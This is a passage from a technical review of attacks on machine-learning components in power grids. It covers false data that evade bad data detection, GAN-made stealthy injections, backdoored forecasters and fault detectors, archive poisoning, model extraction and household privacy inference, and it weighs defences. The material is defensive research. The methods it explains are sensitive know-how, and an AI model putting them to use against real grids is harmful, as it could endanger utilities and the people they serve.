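Queries may still help an attacker. The attacks also differ in how they choose which readings to falsify, and that choice had a large effect. When the experimenters kept the same surrogate but picked the readings at random, the score on the smaller grid fell only to 0.71. The query attacks did more damage on that grid once the limit rose to 12 or 15 readings. An attacker with both live queries and the better selection method would presumably do at least as well as an attacker with only one of them. The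 comparison also has no white-box attacker, so it doesn't measure how much a stolen copy of the weights would add.

The detector was also weak before any attack, finding every damaged line in only 258 of the 1,000 test cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger one. Among those cases, the attack made it miss at least one damaged line 74% of the time on the smaller grid and 46% on the larger. Random changes to the readings had the same effect 24% and 25% of the time. On the larger grid, someone with no knowledge of the detector would have succeeded more than half as often as the attacker who had distilled it.

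Banning queries to a detector does little to protect a utility if an intruder can tap the link that carries the detector's confidence scores, because the intruder can train a surrogate model on the recorded scores. *HKD-ACPA* suggests encrypting the scores or making them coarser, which would leave a surrogate less to learn from. It also suggests authenticating the measurements at the edge of a vulnerable area.

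### Why attacks made for images fail on grids

Bahwal and colleagues measured how well an attack fools a classifier. They did not measure whether the altered data would pass bad data detection, which for many attacks is harder than fooling the classifier.

The earlier example with three meters shows why. The meters should read x, x and 2x, and the actual readings of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 leave a residual of 0.09. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same amount, up or down. If it raises all three readings by 0.5, the residual rises to 0.35, because a real change in the grid would have moved the third reading twice as far as the others. If it raises the first two by 0.5 and lowers the third by 0.5, the residual rises to 0.93. Changes of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 would leave the residual at 0.09, but the method cannot produce them because its steps are all the same size.

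Zografopoulos and colleagues report this effect in the comparison described earlier, where the residual crossed the alarm threshold before the fast gradient sign method began to work well. They conclude that applying image techniques directly to power systems is ineffective. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* found a stronger effect on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The bad data test flagged every set of readings that an attack had changed without accounting for the grid's physics, and every set to which the experimenters had only added random noise.

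An attacker can avoid this by working on the state of the grid instead of the readings. The benchmark's physics-respecting attacker takes the estimated state ŝ, adds a small change d, and alters the readings by

h(ŝ + d) − h(ŝ)

where h is the function that gives the readings for any state. This is the counterpart of a = Hc for a grid model that is not linear, and the altered readings fit together for the same reason. The attacker then searches for the d that best fools the learned detector.

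The benchmark cites an earlier experiment in which an attacker who could query a random forest cut its score on a 14-bus grid from 0.97 to 0.33, using changes that obeyed the physics. Such attacks require knowledge of the grid, because the attacker has to know h. Someone who steals a detector's weights and knows nothing about the grid can calculate changes that fool the detector, but the residual test will probably catch those changes.

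Zografopoulos and colleagues give a measure of the trade-off between evasion and damage described earlier, called change of attack intensity. It compares the altered false data with the original false data, and a value near one means that most of the intended error in the grid state remains.

Power balance and the equipment also impose limits. An attacker who lowers the reported demand in one town can raise it in another, so that the total still matches what the power plants produce. A reading outside the range the equipment can physically reach would look suspicious even if it fitted with all the others. Experiments usually replace these limits with simple rules that a real control centre may not enforce, such as the range of 0.8 to 2 times the original size for the event classifier, or the 25% rule in *HKD-ACPA*.

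### Inputs that no permitted change can flip

The share of safe test cases, introduced earlier, is one measure of how far such limits protect a model. Let C(x) be the set of all inputs that an attacker could substitute for x without breaking a constraint. The measure is

R = the share of test inputs x for which no input in C(x) makes the model give a wrong answer

The event classifier that averages 40 equally weighted PMUs is simple enough that we can calculate R exactly. For example, ten test events might have average frequency deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.11 Hz. An attacker who can shift 20 of the PMUs by 0.1 Hz each moves the average by at most 0.05 Hz. That can flip the three smallest events, so R is 70%. An attacker who can shift only ten PMUs by the same amount moves the average by at most 0.025 Hz and can flip only the smallest event, so R is 90%.

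This calculation doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. R counts every change that the constraints permit, including changes that only an attacker with the model's weights would find, so it measures the protection that remains after everything has leaked. A utility can raise R by authenticating more meters or tightening a check, but not by hiding the model.

R is hard to calculate for a neural network because nobody can try every permitted change. An experiment gives only an upper limit, because a successful attack proves that an input can be flipped, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched badly. In *HKD-ACPA*, for example, the attack hid at least one line in 74% of the eligible cases on the 30-bus grid. The share of those cases in which no permitted change could hide a line is therefore at most 26% and might be zero. Adding a residual test to the constraints could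 raise that share.

### Learning the grid's physics from stolen readings

Physics may require an attacker to know the grid, so it matters whether an outsider can learn about it from data. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, tested an attacker who has only present and past readings from compromised sensors, with no network map, line parameters or information about the detectors.

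The test grid has 300 buses, and an optimisation program placed sensors at 87 of them. The total demand follows a year of real hourly figures from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, but the researchers generated the demand at each bus. The attacker controls 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of the sensor sites, and can read and alter only those.

The attacker uses past readings to estimate how power at these sites varies with voltage. The estimate relies on an approximation familiar to power engineers, in which real power depends mainly on voltage angles and reactive power mainly on voltage magnitudes. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, then produces the false data. The first network proposes changes to the readings, and the second learns to distinguish the altered readings from genuine past ones. The training also penalises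 changes that are inconsistent with the estimated relationships.

Islam and colleagues explain mathematically when such an attack can be detected. Any set of changes to the readings can be split into a part that a shift in the grid's state would explain and a remainder that no shift would. In a linear approximation of the grid, only the remainder affects the residual. The remainder comes from errors in the attacker's estimate of the grid, inconsistencies in the GAN's output, and sensors the attacker doesn't control, whose readings stay the same when they should have changed.

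The attack was tested against ten learned detectors, each set to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal data, and against two residual tests.

- On average the false data got past the learned detectors 84% of the time. The next best of seven rival attacks managed 57%.
- The false data passed one residual test 83% of the time and the other 86%.
- The attack evaded the learned detectors 82% of the time with 9 sensor sites and 89% with 52, but only 78% with all 87.

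The drop at the end came with a larger effect on the grid estimate. The sizes of the errors in estimated demand at each bus added up to 16% of total demand with 9 sites and 31% with all 87. The average over all four levels of access was 22%, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Errors at different buses largely cancelled out, so the estimate of total demand was wrong by only about 30 megawatts on average, and an operator who checked only the total would have noticed almost nothing. The researchers did not simulate what the control centre would do with the wrong estimate, so the effect on the physical grid is unknown.

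Three of the ten detectors also checked whether the readings were consistent with the grid's physics. These checks helped much more against simpler attacks, which ignore how the grid behaves, than against the GAN attack, which learns its behaviour. An attack that prepares its changes on a surrogate detector evaded an ordinary graph-based detector 90% of the time, but evaded the version with physical checks only 12% of the time. The GAN attack still evaded the strongest physics-checking detector 74% of the time.

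A detector that flags 16% of false readings and 5% of normal ones is poor at judging a single hour, but the attacker may have to keep up the deception for days. At those rates, each detector would raise nearly four alarms a day during an attack, compared with a little over one on an ordinary day. A utility that counted alarms over a week might notice the difference. The attacker also needs a long history of data to learn from. The experiment's training data covered about 70% of a year, and an intruder would have to collect such data unnoticed or steal an archive.

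The experiment varies the attacker's access more than their knowledge. Each additional sensor site gives the attacker more data to read and more to write, so the results can't show which of the two matters. The study also has no comparison with an attacker who has the true network map. It does show that an attacker can do without the map in a simulation where the network never changes. A real network's topology changes with every maintenance outage, so relationships the attacker learned earlier may no longer hold.

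### False data that are too clean

Generated data can be less realistic than real meter readings, because real meters make small random errors and a model that learns to imitate readings tends to leave them out.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, trace this lack of noise to how developers train such models. Training usually penalises the squared difference between the generated reading and the real one, and predicting the average reading for each situation minimises that penalty. Random errors average out to nearly nothing, so the ideal generator reproduces the pattern of the grid and suppresses the noise.

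Missing noise is hard to see in the raw readings because the daily rise and fall of demand is far larger than the meters' errors. State estimation subtracts whatever a change in the grid's state can explain, leaving a residual that is mostly noise. False data without noise therefore produce a suspiciously small residual. Ordinary bad data detection misses them because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large.

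Adding a lower threshold fixes this. Suppose a grid has 100 more readings than unknowns. The squared length of the residual, suitably scaled, is then about 100 on average and lies between 74 and 130 in 95% of normal cases. If false data contained errors of only half the usual size, the value would be about 25, because halving the errors divides their square by four. A test that flags only values above 124 would miss these data, while a test that flags values below 74 or above 130 would catch them. Both tests raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases.

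In experiments on 14-bus and 118-bus grids, the two-sided test detected up to 99% of three kinds of generated attack, while the ordinary test detected at most 5% at a similar false alarm rate. The two-sided test only adds a second threshold on a number that the control centre already calculates, so the defender needs no examples of attacks and no new equipment.

This result does not yet meet the standard set by Kerckhoffs's principle, because Liu and colleagues exclude attackers who know about the test and adapt to it. An obvious adaptation is to add random noise to the generated readings. The noise would have to match the size of each meter's errors, since too much would trigger the upper threshold, but an attacker with a long history of readings might estimate this size well enough. The test needs so few resources that a utility could reasonably use it anyway, without relying on it against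 an informed attacker.

The test applies best to attacks that replace the readings completely, but these require far more write access. The attack by Islam and colleagues adds changes to the genuine readings, so much of the meters' real noise probably survives. Islam and colleagues also tried an alternative GAN that generates complete readings. Its readings passed a residual test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when the attacker controlled 60% or fewer, because the generated readings were inconsistent with the genuine ones.

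### When the test decides the winner

The same model can look secure or insecure depending on how researchers test it. The quantum benchmark measured this on a widely used dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The data come from a laboratory testbed with two generators, two lines and four relays, each with a PMU, and a detector has to tell attacks from natural events. The benchmark compares six conventional types of model with two that use simulated quantum circuits. It scores them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, where guessing scores about 0.50.

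How the data were divided into training and test sets had a large effect on the scores. The data come in 15 files, and neighbouring rows in a file are often nearly identical. Researchers commonly shuffle all the rows before dividing them. Doing so here left 46% of the test rows with a near-copy in the training set, and the best conventional model scored 0.905. When the experimenters set aside whole files for testing, the same model scored 0.594. According to the benchmark paper, five earlier studies that report scores of 0.89 to 0.94 all drew training and test rows from the same files.

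This matters for attack experiments because a detector that has memorised its test cases starts with a higher score than it could reach in service, so its score seems to fall more steeply under attack than it would in a control room. The experiment by Bahwal and colleagues may have a mild form of this problem. Each generator in their data trips 15 times under slightly different loads, and they do not say whether they kept all of a generator's trips together in either the training set or the test set.

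The choice of attack can matter even more. One of the quantum models, a support vector machine that compares inputs using a quantum circuit, scored 0.56 on clean data. It still scored 0.52 under an attack prepared on a conventional neural network and transferred to it, which makes the model appear robust. An attack prepared on the model itself, with full knowledge, reduced the score to 0.01. The transferred attack had little performance to remove because the model was hardly better than guessing on clean data, and a test using only that attack would have missed a nearly complete failure.

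The quality of the surrogate also affected the result. With a poorly trained surrogate, attacks transferred over four times more strongly in one direction between two models than in the other. This asymmetry vanished once the experimenters trained the surrogate properly, but until then it could have been mistaken for a difference between quantum and conventional models. An attack that used about 600 queries per input was also unreliable. It overestimated the change needed to flip some inputs, which random noise within a smaller limit had already flipped.

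Rankings based on small differences can easily change. When whole files were held out, the best conventional model in a matched comparison beat the quantum one by about 0.01 on average, but the quantum model did better in 7 of 20 ways of dividing the files. The ranking on the 500-bus grid also depends on the attacker. Gradient boosting was more robust than logistic regression against the gray-box attacker, but the white-box attacker defeated both models with a handful of PMUs.

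The benchmark lists seven such choices in all, but their effects differ between systems. Three had the same effect on data from a gas pipeline, though for two of them it was within the range of chance, and two more had part of the effect. None of the four tested on simulated power grids had the full effect. A reader can use the list to look for possible faults in another study, but should not assume that the study has them.

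### The results side by side

Rows with the same letter in the table come from the same test and can be compared. The tests use different grids, detectors and measures of success, so a larger fall in one test than in another does not mean a stronger attack.

| Test | Study and target | What the attacker knows about the learned component | What the attacker can alter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
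| A | Bahwal and colleagues, event classifiers, 500 buses | All the parameters | 2 or 3 of 95 PMUs | AUC falls to almost 0% |
| A | The same | The preliminary step, but not the model | 1 to 20 PMUs | AUC falls by less |
| B | *HKD-ACPA*, line detector, 30 buses | Past outputs | Up to 9 readings | F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.52 |
| B | The same | Answers to live queries | Up to 9 readings | F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.53 |
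| C | *HKD-ACPA*, line detector, 118 buses | Past outputs | Up to 9 readings | F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.63 |
| C | The same | Answers to live queries | Up to 9 readings | F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.66 |
| D | Islam and colleagues, ten detectors, 300 buses | Nothing | 9 of 87 sensor sites | 82% of false data evade detection |
| D | The same | Nothing | All 87 sensor sites | 78% of false data evade detection |
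| E | Quantum benchmark, one quantum model, laboratory testbed | All the parameters | All inputs, within a limit | Macro-F1 falls from 0.56 to 0.01 |
| E | The same | A surrogate with the same training data | All inputs, within a limit | Macro-F1 falls from 0.56 to 0.52 |

Tests A and E both compare an attacker who has full knowledge with one who uses a surrogate, and the attacker with full knowledge did more damage in both. But the surrogates were a different type of model from the target, so both tests probably overstate how well secrecy would protect against an attacker who had guessed the type correctly. Tests B and C compare two sources of partial knowledge, and the small differences between them may reflect the attack methods more than the knowledge. Throughout Test D, the attacker knows nothing about the detectors.

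### Simulated grids and free access

Only test E uses data from physical equipment, a small testbed. The others use simulations, and simulated data can be much easier to classify than measured data. In the quantum benchmark, the best conventional model scored over 0.99 on both simulated grids when it received eight inputs. With eight inputs from the testbed, the best score was 0.60, even with shuffled rows. Simulation does not explain the whole gap, because the testbed data include false commands and altered relay settings as well as false readings. Still, a detector that separates attacks from normal operation almost perfectly in a simulation may be far less reliable in a control room, where sensors drift and operators switch lines for maintenance. These conditions would also make the attacker's surrogate less reliable.

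Each experiment also gives the attacker write access at the start. The attacker in *HKD-ACPA* can disconnect lines, block an area's measurements and falsify the readings around it within one monitoring cycle. Islam and colleagues give their weakest attacker nine sensor sites, each with both a PMU and the unit that reports to SCADA. Neither study has to estimate how hard this access would be to gain, because both examine what happens afterwards.

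The success rates therefore apply only to attackers who already have access. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of the nine sites unnoticed. With the 82% evasion rate measured for nine sites, the chance that a given set of false readings gets through is about 4%. If better secrecy cut the evasion rate to 60%, that chance would fall to 3%. If better protection of the sites instead cut the chance of access to 1%, the chance of false readings getting through would be no more than 1%, even if the attacker evaded the detector every time.

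## Experiments in which the attacker shapes the model before delivery

The attackers in the experiments described so far targeted a finished model that someone else had trained honestly. A supplier insider may train the model themselves, so the difficulty is getting the tampered model past the buyer.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this threat model in *BadNets*. In their main scenario, a customer outsources the training and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. The trainer cannot see that test set or change the network's design, but can do anything else. In one experiment, tampered networks for reading handwritten digits had an error rate on ordinary images at most 0.17 percentage points above an untampered network's. When one pixel in the corner was bright, they output the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the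 time. In a second scenario, the customer downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task.

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, found far less research on poisoning in power grids than on evasion, and attribute the gap to an assumption that training is secure. The poisoning studies they found targeted applications including load forecasting, energy pricing and electricity theft detection.

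Ordinary poisoning can do great damage but is hard to hide. In *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data changed a smart-home consumption forecast by up to 287%. Anyone who compared such a forecast with the meter readings would probably notice. A backdoor avoids this kind of detection by leaving the model's performance on ordinary inputs almost intact.

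### Backdoored forecasts in distribution networks

A distribution network operator may forecast the next day's solar and wind output and feed the forecast into a program that schedules batteries, vehicle charging and voltage equipment. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested GridTroj, a backdoor in such a forecaster. The attacker wants the program to choose a costly or unsafe schedule.

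This attacker needs write access twice. Before delivery, they insert triggers into the training data and replace the values that follow each trigger with a false pattern. Once the model is in service, they insert the trigger into the recent measurements it takes as input.

The paper calls its attacker black-box, but that label fits the method poorly. A black-box attacker, as the paper describes it, sees the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the scheduling program but not the forecaster's design or parameters. The published procedure trains the forecaster and the trigger generator in alternation and produces a backdoored model as well as poisoned data, so anyone who follows it knows the weights. The results fit an engineer at a forecasting vendor better than someone who only contributes data. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes the second kind of attacker, who controls a training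 dataset but does not know what model the buyer will fit to it.

Earlier backdoor methods used a simple shape for the false forecast and measured success by how closely the model's forecast followed it. In GridTroj, the attacker instead starts from real past data and searches for forecast patterns that would lead the scheduling program to a bad decision.

Chen and colleagues ran three scheduling tasks on four standard test networks of 13 to 123 buses, with 200 scenarios for each combination. Each forecast covered a day in 15-minute steps. They applied the resulting schedule to the true solar and wind output, then compared the outcome with that of the best schedule possible with a perfect forecast. The table gives averages over the four networks.

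| Task | Shortfall from the best schedule, honest forecaster | Shortfall, triggered backdoor | Voltages out of range, honest forecaster | Voltages out of range, triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both together, with vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The 87% refers to a score that adds power losses to penalties for voltage violations, so it does not mean the utility's bill nearly doubles. Voltages left the permitted range (within 5% of nominal) less than 1% of the time on average, and most of the harm in the other two tasks was economic.

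In a worked case on the 33-bus network, the false forecast overestimated solar output, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and cut or interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. The voltage equipment settings did not change. When the simulation did not let the operator cut vehicle charging in real time, the program could not find a workable schedule. The size of the harm therefore depends on how much the operator can still correct during the day. The vehicle-charging plan and the day-ahead switching decisions stayed fixed in these tests, and a network that reschedules every hour would presumably recover some of the loss.

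On clean data, the backdoored forecaster's average error was 4% to 16% higher than that of the forecaster without a backdoor. A buyer would notice this only by training a backdoor-free model of the same type for comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested two general anomaly detectors, each trained on clean data, against GridTroj. Both had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Checks against physical limits also found almost nothing. These results show only that the attack evades general-purpose checks, because Chen and colleagues did not test retraining or any defence designed for backdoors.

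*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an older attack that the paper uses for comparison, was even harder to detect from accuracy on clean data. It changed the average error on that data by less than 1%, while steering forecasts up to 720 steps ahead. The attacker runs the training platform and later writes the trigger into a few inputs, for example by tampering with smart meters or a data feed.

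### Hidden faults on a 123-bus feeder

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* applies a backdoor attack to a model that finds faults on a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder. The model compares a snapshot of the grid's readings with written descriptions of possible conditions and picks the closest match. The simulated faults are overvoltages and voltage drops.

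The attacker needs a role in training the model and compromised nodes on the feeder that can alter readings before the model receives them. Once the model is in use, a small neural network run by the attacker adds the trigger to those readings, so that a real fault looks like normal operation.

During training, the attacker adds triggers only to examples of normal operation and leaves their labels unchanged, so an engineer who audited the labels would find no errors.

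The backdoored model was 84% accurate on clean data, compared with 87% for a model without the backdoor. A buyer who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate would need roughly 800 independent test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. The buyer would also have to know that a model without the backdoor scores 87%.

When the trigger was present, the F1 score for each type of fault fell, and it fell further as the poisoned share of the training data rose. The score for normal operation held steady. The paper plots these results without giving the values, and it describes the attack as successful with 10% of the data poisoned. It tests no defences. The paper is evidence that such a backdoor is possible, but weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere, because it covers only one simulated feeder and one unusual model design.

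### False events in a micro-PMU archive

An attacker may be able to write to the training archive but not to live data. Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad studied this case in *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements*, using real measurements from two micro-PMUs, which are PMUs built for distribution networks. The targeted classifier decides whether a disturbance began on the local feeder or elsewhere. It reduces each event to two numbers, which measure how closely the sensors' readings move together, and draws a boundary between the two classes.

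The attacker has white-box knowledge and adds false events to the archive to shift the classifier's decision boundary. The attack uses no trigger, so the classifier then mislabels ordinary events. A curved boundary lost more accuracy than a straight one, probably because it can bend around the false points. The curved boundary is still the better choice when nobody tampers with the data.

Kamal and colleagues also propose a way to detect the poisoning. The utility drops some events at random, retrains the classifier and measures the share of all possible inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. It repeats this many times and keeps the largest value:

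Γ = the largest disagreement over all the random drops

The experimenters used 250 training events, 16% of them false, and dropped 40 events at a time. Over 100 repeats, Γ was 5.4% for the poisoned archive and 1.4% for a clean one. For comparison, they also tried a standard clustering method, which mistook many genuine events for outliers.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no list of correct answers. But the experimenters could easily choose an alarm threshold between 3% and 5% because they had a clean version of the same archive, which a utility would not have. They also suggest that the method can estimate the number of false events, since Γ grew more slowly once they dropped more than 16% of the data. Dropping 40 events at random removes only six or seven of the 40 false ones on average, so it is unclear why the slope should change there. The estimate also comes from only one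 archive.

The test would probably also miss a backdoor, because it detects boundary shifts over a large area and a backdoor may change the model's output only in a tiny region around the trigger.

### Why a backdoored model can pass an acceptance test

Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance in a fraction p of ordinary disturbances. The chance that N independent test cases all lack it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when

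p ≈ 3/N

If none of 1,000 test cases contains the trigger, the buyer can be 95% confident that it occurs naturally in fewer than about 0.3% of disturbances. With 10,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.03%.

This limit applies only when the trigger occurs by chance. An attacker who can write to the live data can insert the trigger whenever they choose, however rare it is in nature. A rare trigger also helps the attacker, because it is unlikely to appear during testing or expose the backdoor early. Adding test cases does not solve the problem, and neither does keeping them private, since the trainer in *BadNets* never saw the customer's test set. Gu and colleagues point out that a validation set containing only clean images cannot expose the attack.

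The limit is more useful against the vendor's engineer in the earlier event-classifier example, who could not write to live PMU data and so needed a trigger that occurs on its own. If the grid has 200 disturbances a year and the trigger occurs naturally in fewer than 0.3% of them, it will appear fewer than 0.6 times a year on average. This holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble future conditions. A thousand recordings from one stormy week are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent cases, and tests from last winter would not contain a trigger that appears only in a heatwave.

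### What a buyer can check

Provenance records show who supplied the data, code and weights, and a digital signature shows that the installed file is the one the vendor released. These measures can expose someone who swaps the file on a server, but not a vendor's engineer who tampers with the model before the vendor signs it. Hong and colleagues propose that trainers supply a mathematical proof that they followed the agreed training procedure, but consider this difficult at present, partly because training hardware introduces randomness. Even a valid proof would not show that the data were clean, and following the agreed procedure with poisoned data produces a poisoned model.

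Retraining from scratch on trusted data would have stopped the vendor's engineer in the event-classifier example, but it does not protect against false events already in the buyer's own archive. It also requires skills and computing power that many utilities buy from the vendor.

A cheaper option is fine-tuning, which continues training from the delivered weights. The evidence for it is mixed:

- Xiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on half of the training data removed their backdoor almost entirely. No other defence they tested did so.
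- In *BadNets*, a user retrained only the last layers of a tampered road-sign network, to adapt it from American signs to Swedish ones. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 74.9%, slightly better than an honest network's 72.7%. With the trigger present, it fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the honest network.
- Hong and colleagues wrote backdoors directly into the weights of image classifiers, and these largely survived a short period of fine-tuning.

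A buyer who fine-tunes the model also can't easily tell whether this removed the backdoor. If the backdoor changes the error on clean data by less than 1%, that error will look much the same whether or not the backdoor remains.

Screening means searching the training data, the model or the live inputs for signs of tampering. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting models and tested them on records of road traffic, weather and electricity transformers. Filters for suspicious training examples achieved little because they assess all the variables in a stretch of time together. The attacker had altered only 30% of the variables, so the normal ones masked the tampering. Other defences look for examples that a model learns unusually quickly, but the forecasting models soon fitted poisoned and clean examples about equally well. Detectors for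 live inputs were no better, and none had an average AUC above 0.61.

TimeGuard, the defence Nguyen and colleagues propose, selects trustworthy data one variable at a time during training. They measured the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target, so a larger distance is better for the defender. On the traffic data, against the more sophisticated of two attacks, the distance was 14.2 with no defence, 22.4 with the best existing one and 39.3 with TimeGuard. The error on clean data rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. But whoever trains the model has to run TimeGuard, so it could protect an honest vendor from a poisoned dataset, or a utility that trains its own models, but not a utility whose vendor is the attacker.

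Hong and colleagues doubt that any screening tool could find every backdoor in a finished network, and compare the task to finding hidden functions in a compiled program. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, note that the hardware attack by Clements and Lao changes the network's calculations but not its weights, so inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it. To detect such an attack, a utility could run the same weights on processors from two manufacturers and compare the outputs on live data. The outputs would differ when the trigger appeared, unless both processors contained the same altered part. None of the power-system experiments described here tests tampered hardware.

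Physical cross-checks do not require access to the model. In the GridTroj experiments, they caught some of the data from older attacks, such as solar output at night and wind power that did not match the wind speed. They missed GridTroj, whose false patterns begin as real data and stay within physical limits.

Checking the model's output may work better, because a false forecast must differ from what will really happen to cause harm. The operator could compare the forecast with one from another supplier that has its own data feed. This would fail if both suppliers had trained on the same poisoned archive, or if the two forecasts differed by no more than honest forecasts usually do. The GridTroj study does not test this check, so the case for it is still theoretical.

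The fault model is easier to check because its faults are voltages that are too high or too low. A plain alarm on each voltage reading would catch many of the faults that the triggered model misses. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to move the readings back inside the normal range, which is a much larger change than a subtle trigger.

### The access that these experiments grant

Like the experiments on finished models, these studies give the attacker access at the start. None tests how the attacker would get the job, avoid a colleague's review or break into the vendor.

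The difficulty of an attack depends partly on what share of the training data the attacker must alter. Xiang and colleagues' attack still worked with 1% of the examples poisoned. An engineer who runs the training can alter a large share as easily as a small one. A technician who can only add entries to an event log would find it much harder to slip 40 false disturbances into an archive of 250, because each would need a plausible date and location, and someone might remember that nothing happened that day.

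GridTroj and the fault-localisation attack also require write access to live data. Chen and colleagues argue that this is plausible in distribution networks, where consumers and outside firms run much of the solar, wind and battery equipment and its communications are often weak. Their attacker needs only a few feeds, as the shortfall in the task that includes vehicle charging was still 22% with one of the seven input variables poisoned, compared with 28% with three.

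However, they also assume that a different vendor manages each data stream or forecasting model and cannot access the other vendors' data. The engineer who trains the forecaster would then need an accomplice or a break-in to insert the trigger, unless the forecaster's vendor also handles one of the feeds. A company that provides forecasting as an online service may do both, since it collects the measurements and runs the model.

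An employee with both kinds of access could send the utility a false forecast without using a backdoor. But a backdoor can still work after the employee leaves the company, provided that someone can insert the trigger, and it makes the false forecast look like an ordinary model error. A utility can reduce this opportunity by collecting the measurements through its own systems, so that the firm that trains the model never handles the live feed.

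## Experiments on extracting models and training data

An engineer at a vendor already has the model's weights, the utility's training data and perhaps its network diagrams. An outsider could steal copies, but may also work out much of this information without a break-in. Model extraction means building a surrogate, either by querying the target model or by training on similar data. Training-data inference means deducing facts about the records a model learned from. An outsider may also piece together knowledge of the grid from public maps, without access to any model.

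### Imitating a load forecaster

A load forecaster is probably the easiest component to imitate, because it learns mainly from demand and weather records, which are often public. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes two options for an attacker who knows only the general family of the model. They can train a surrogate on a substitute record of past demand or, if they have no such record, send the real forecaster a limited number of inputs and study its outputs.

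*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) tested an attack on load forecasts for Switzerland using a surrogate model. The attacker had data with the same features and statistical distribution as the real model's training data, but never queried the real model. False temperatures prepared on the surrogate also caused large errors in the real model's forecasts.

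That attack depends on having similar data. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) surveyed 34 papers and found four that used surrogates, all of which assumed that the attacker had such data. This assumption is reasonable for national demand but much less so for a stability classifier, which is usually trained on simulations of the utility's confidential network model. There appear to be no published attempts to extract a stability classifier or a model that a utility hosts in the cloud.

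*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) describes an attacker who uses two queries to estimate the effect of each input value on a forecast. A forecaster that takes five variables for each of the past 24 hours has 120 input values, so a full estimate needs 240 queries. A vendor's test engineer could send all 240 in seconds, but someone who could obtain only one forecast an hour would need ten days, and the real inputs would have changed by then.

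### What a household's forecaster gives away

Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues (2023), in *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy*, measured how much a forecaster reveals about the household whose data trained it. They trained a separate neural-network forecaster for each of 4,233 Irish homes, using half-hourly meter readings that covered 536 days on average. The attacker can query a home's forecaster and knows the model type, but cannot see its weights or training settings.

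The attacker also has meter readings and survey answers from other homes. Aly and colleagues gave the attacker data from 80% of the homes and tested the attack on the remaining 20%. The attacker trains a forecaster for each home they have data on, then makes each forecaster generate an artificial consumption record by feeding its forecasts back in as inputs. The attacker then trains a classifier to link patterns in these records to survey answers, such as whether the resident lives alone. For comparison, the researchers trained the same type of classifier on the real meter readings.

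The table gives the AUC for each fact about the household. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fact about the household | From the real meter readings | From the forecaster alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone lives alone | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Has children | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| Chief earner is retired | 84.2% | 74.1% |
| Has a games console | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| Cooks with electricity | 75.7% | 68.3% |
| Has a desktop computer | 69.3% | 68.2% |
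| Age of the house | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Type of house | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Average | 77.1% | 71.4% |

On average, an attacker with only the forecaster had about four-fifths of the advantage over guessing that an attacker with the real readings had. Aly and colleagues chose forecasters that took up less storage than the readings, so the forecasters could not contain a full copy.

The AUC of 81% measures how well the attacker ranks homes, not the share of homes the attacker gets right. Only 19% of the homes had a single occupant, so someone who guessed that no home had a single occupant would be right about 81% of them without any attack.

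The attacker's data also came from the same trial as the target's, so the two datasets were more similar than an outsider could usually expect. More importantly for control centres, each forecaster was trained on data from one home. A regional forecaster is trained on the combined demand of many thousands of customers, in which one home's habits nearly disappear. A closer parallel would be a forecaster for a single large customer, such as a steelworks, whose production schedule might be commercially sensitive.

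In *SoK*, a survey of privacy methods, Oualha (2025) defines property inference as deducing general facts about a training set. Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) gives the example of a patient's heart recording. Membership matters less for a load forecaster, because everyone already assumes that the utility trained it on last winter's demand.

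Property inference could be more useful to someone attacking a grid. An attacker who learned that a detector's training data contained no examples of a certain kind of false reading would know to try that kind. Oualha also notes that models tend to memorise rare or unique classes. This is a concern for disturbance classifiers, whose archives contain few examples of the most serious events.

### Explanations that help operators and attackers

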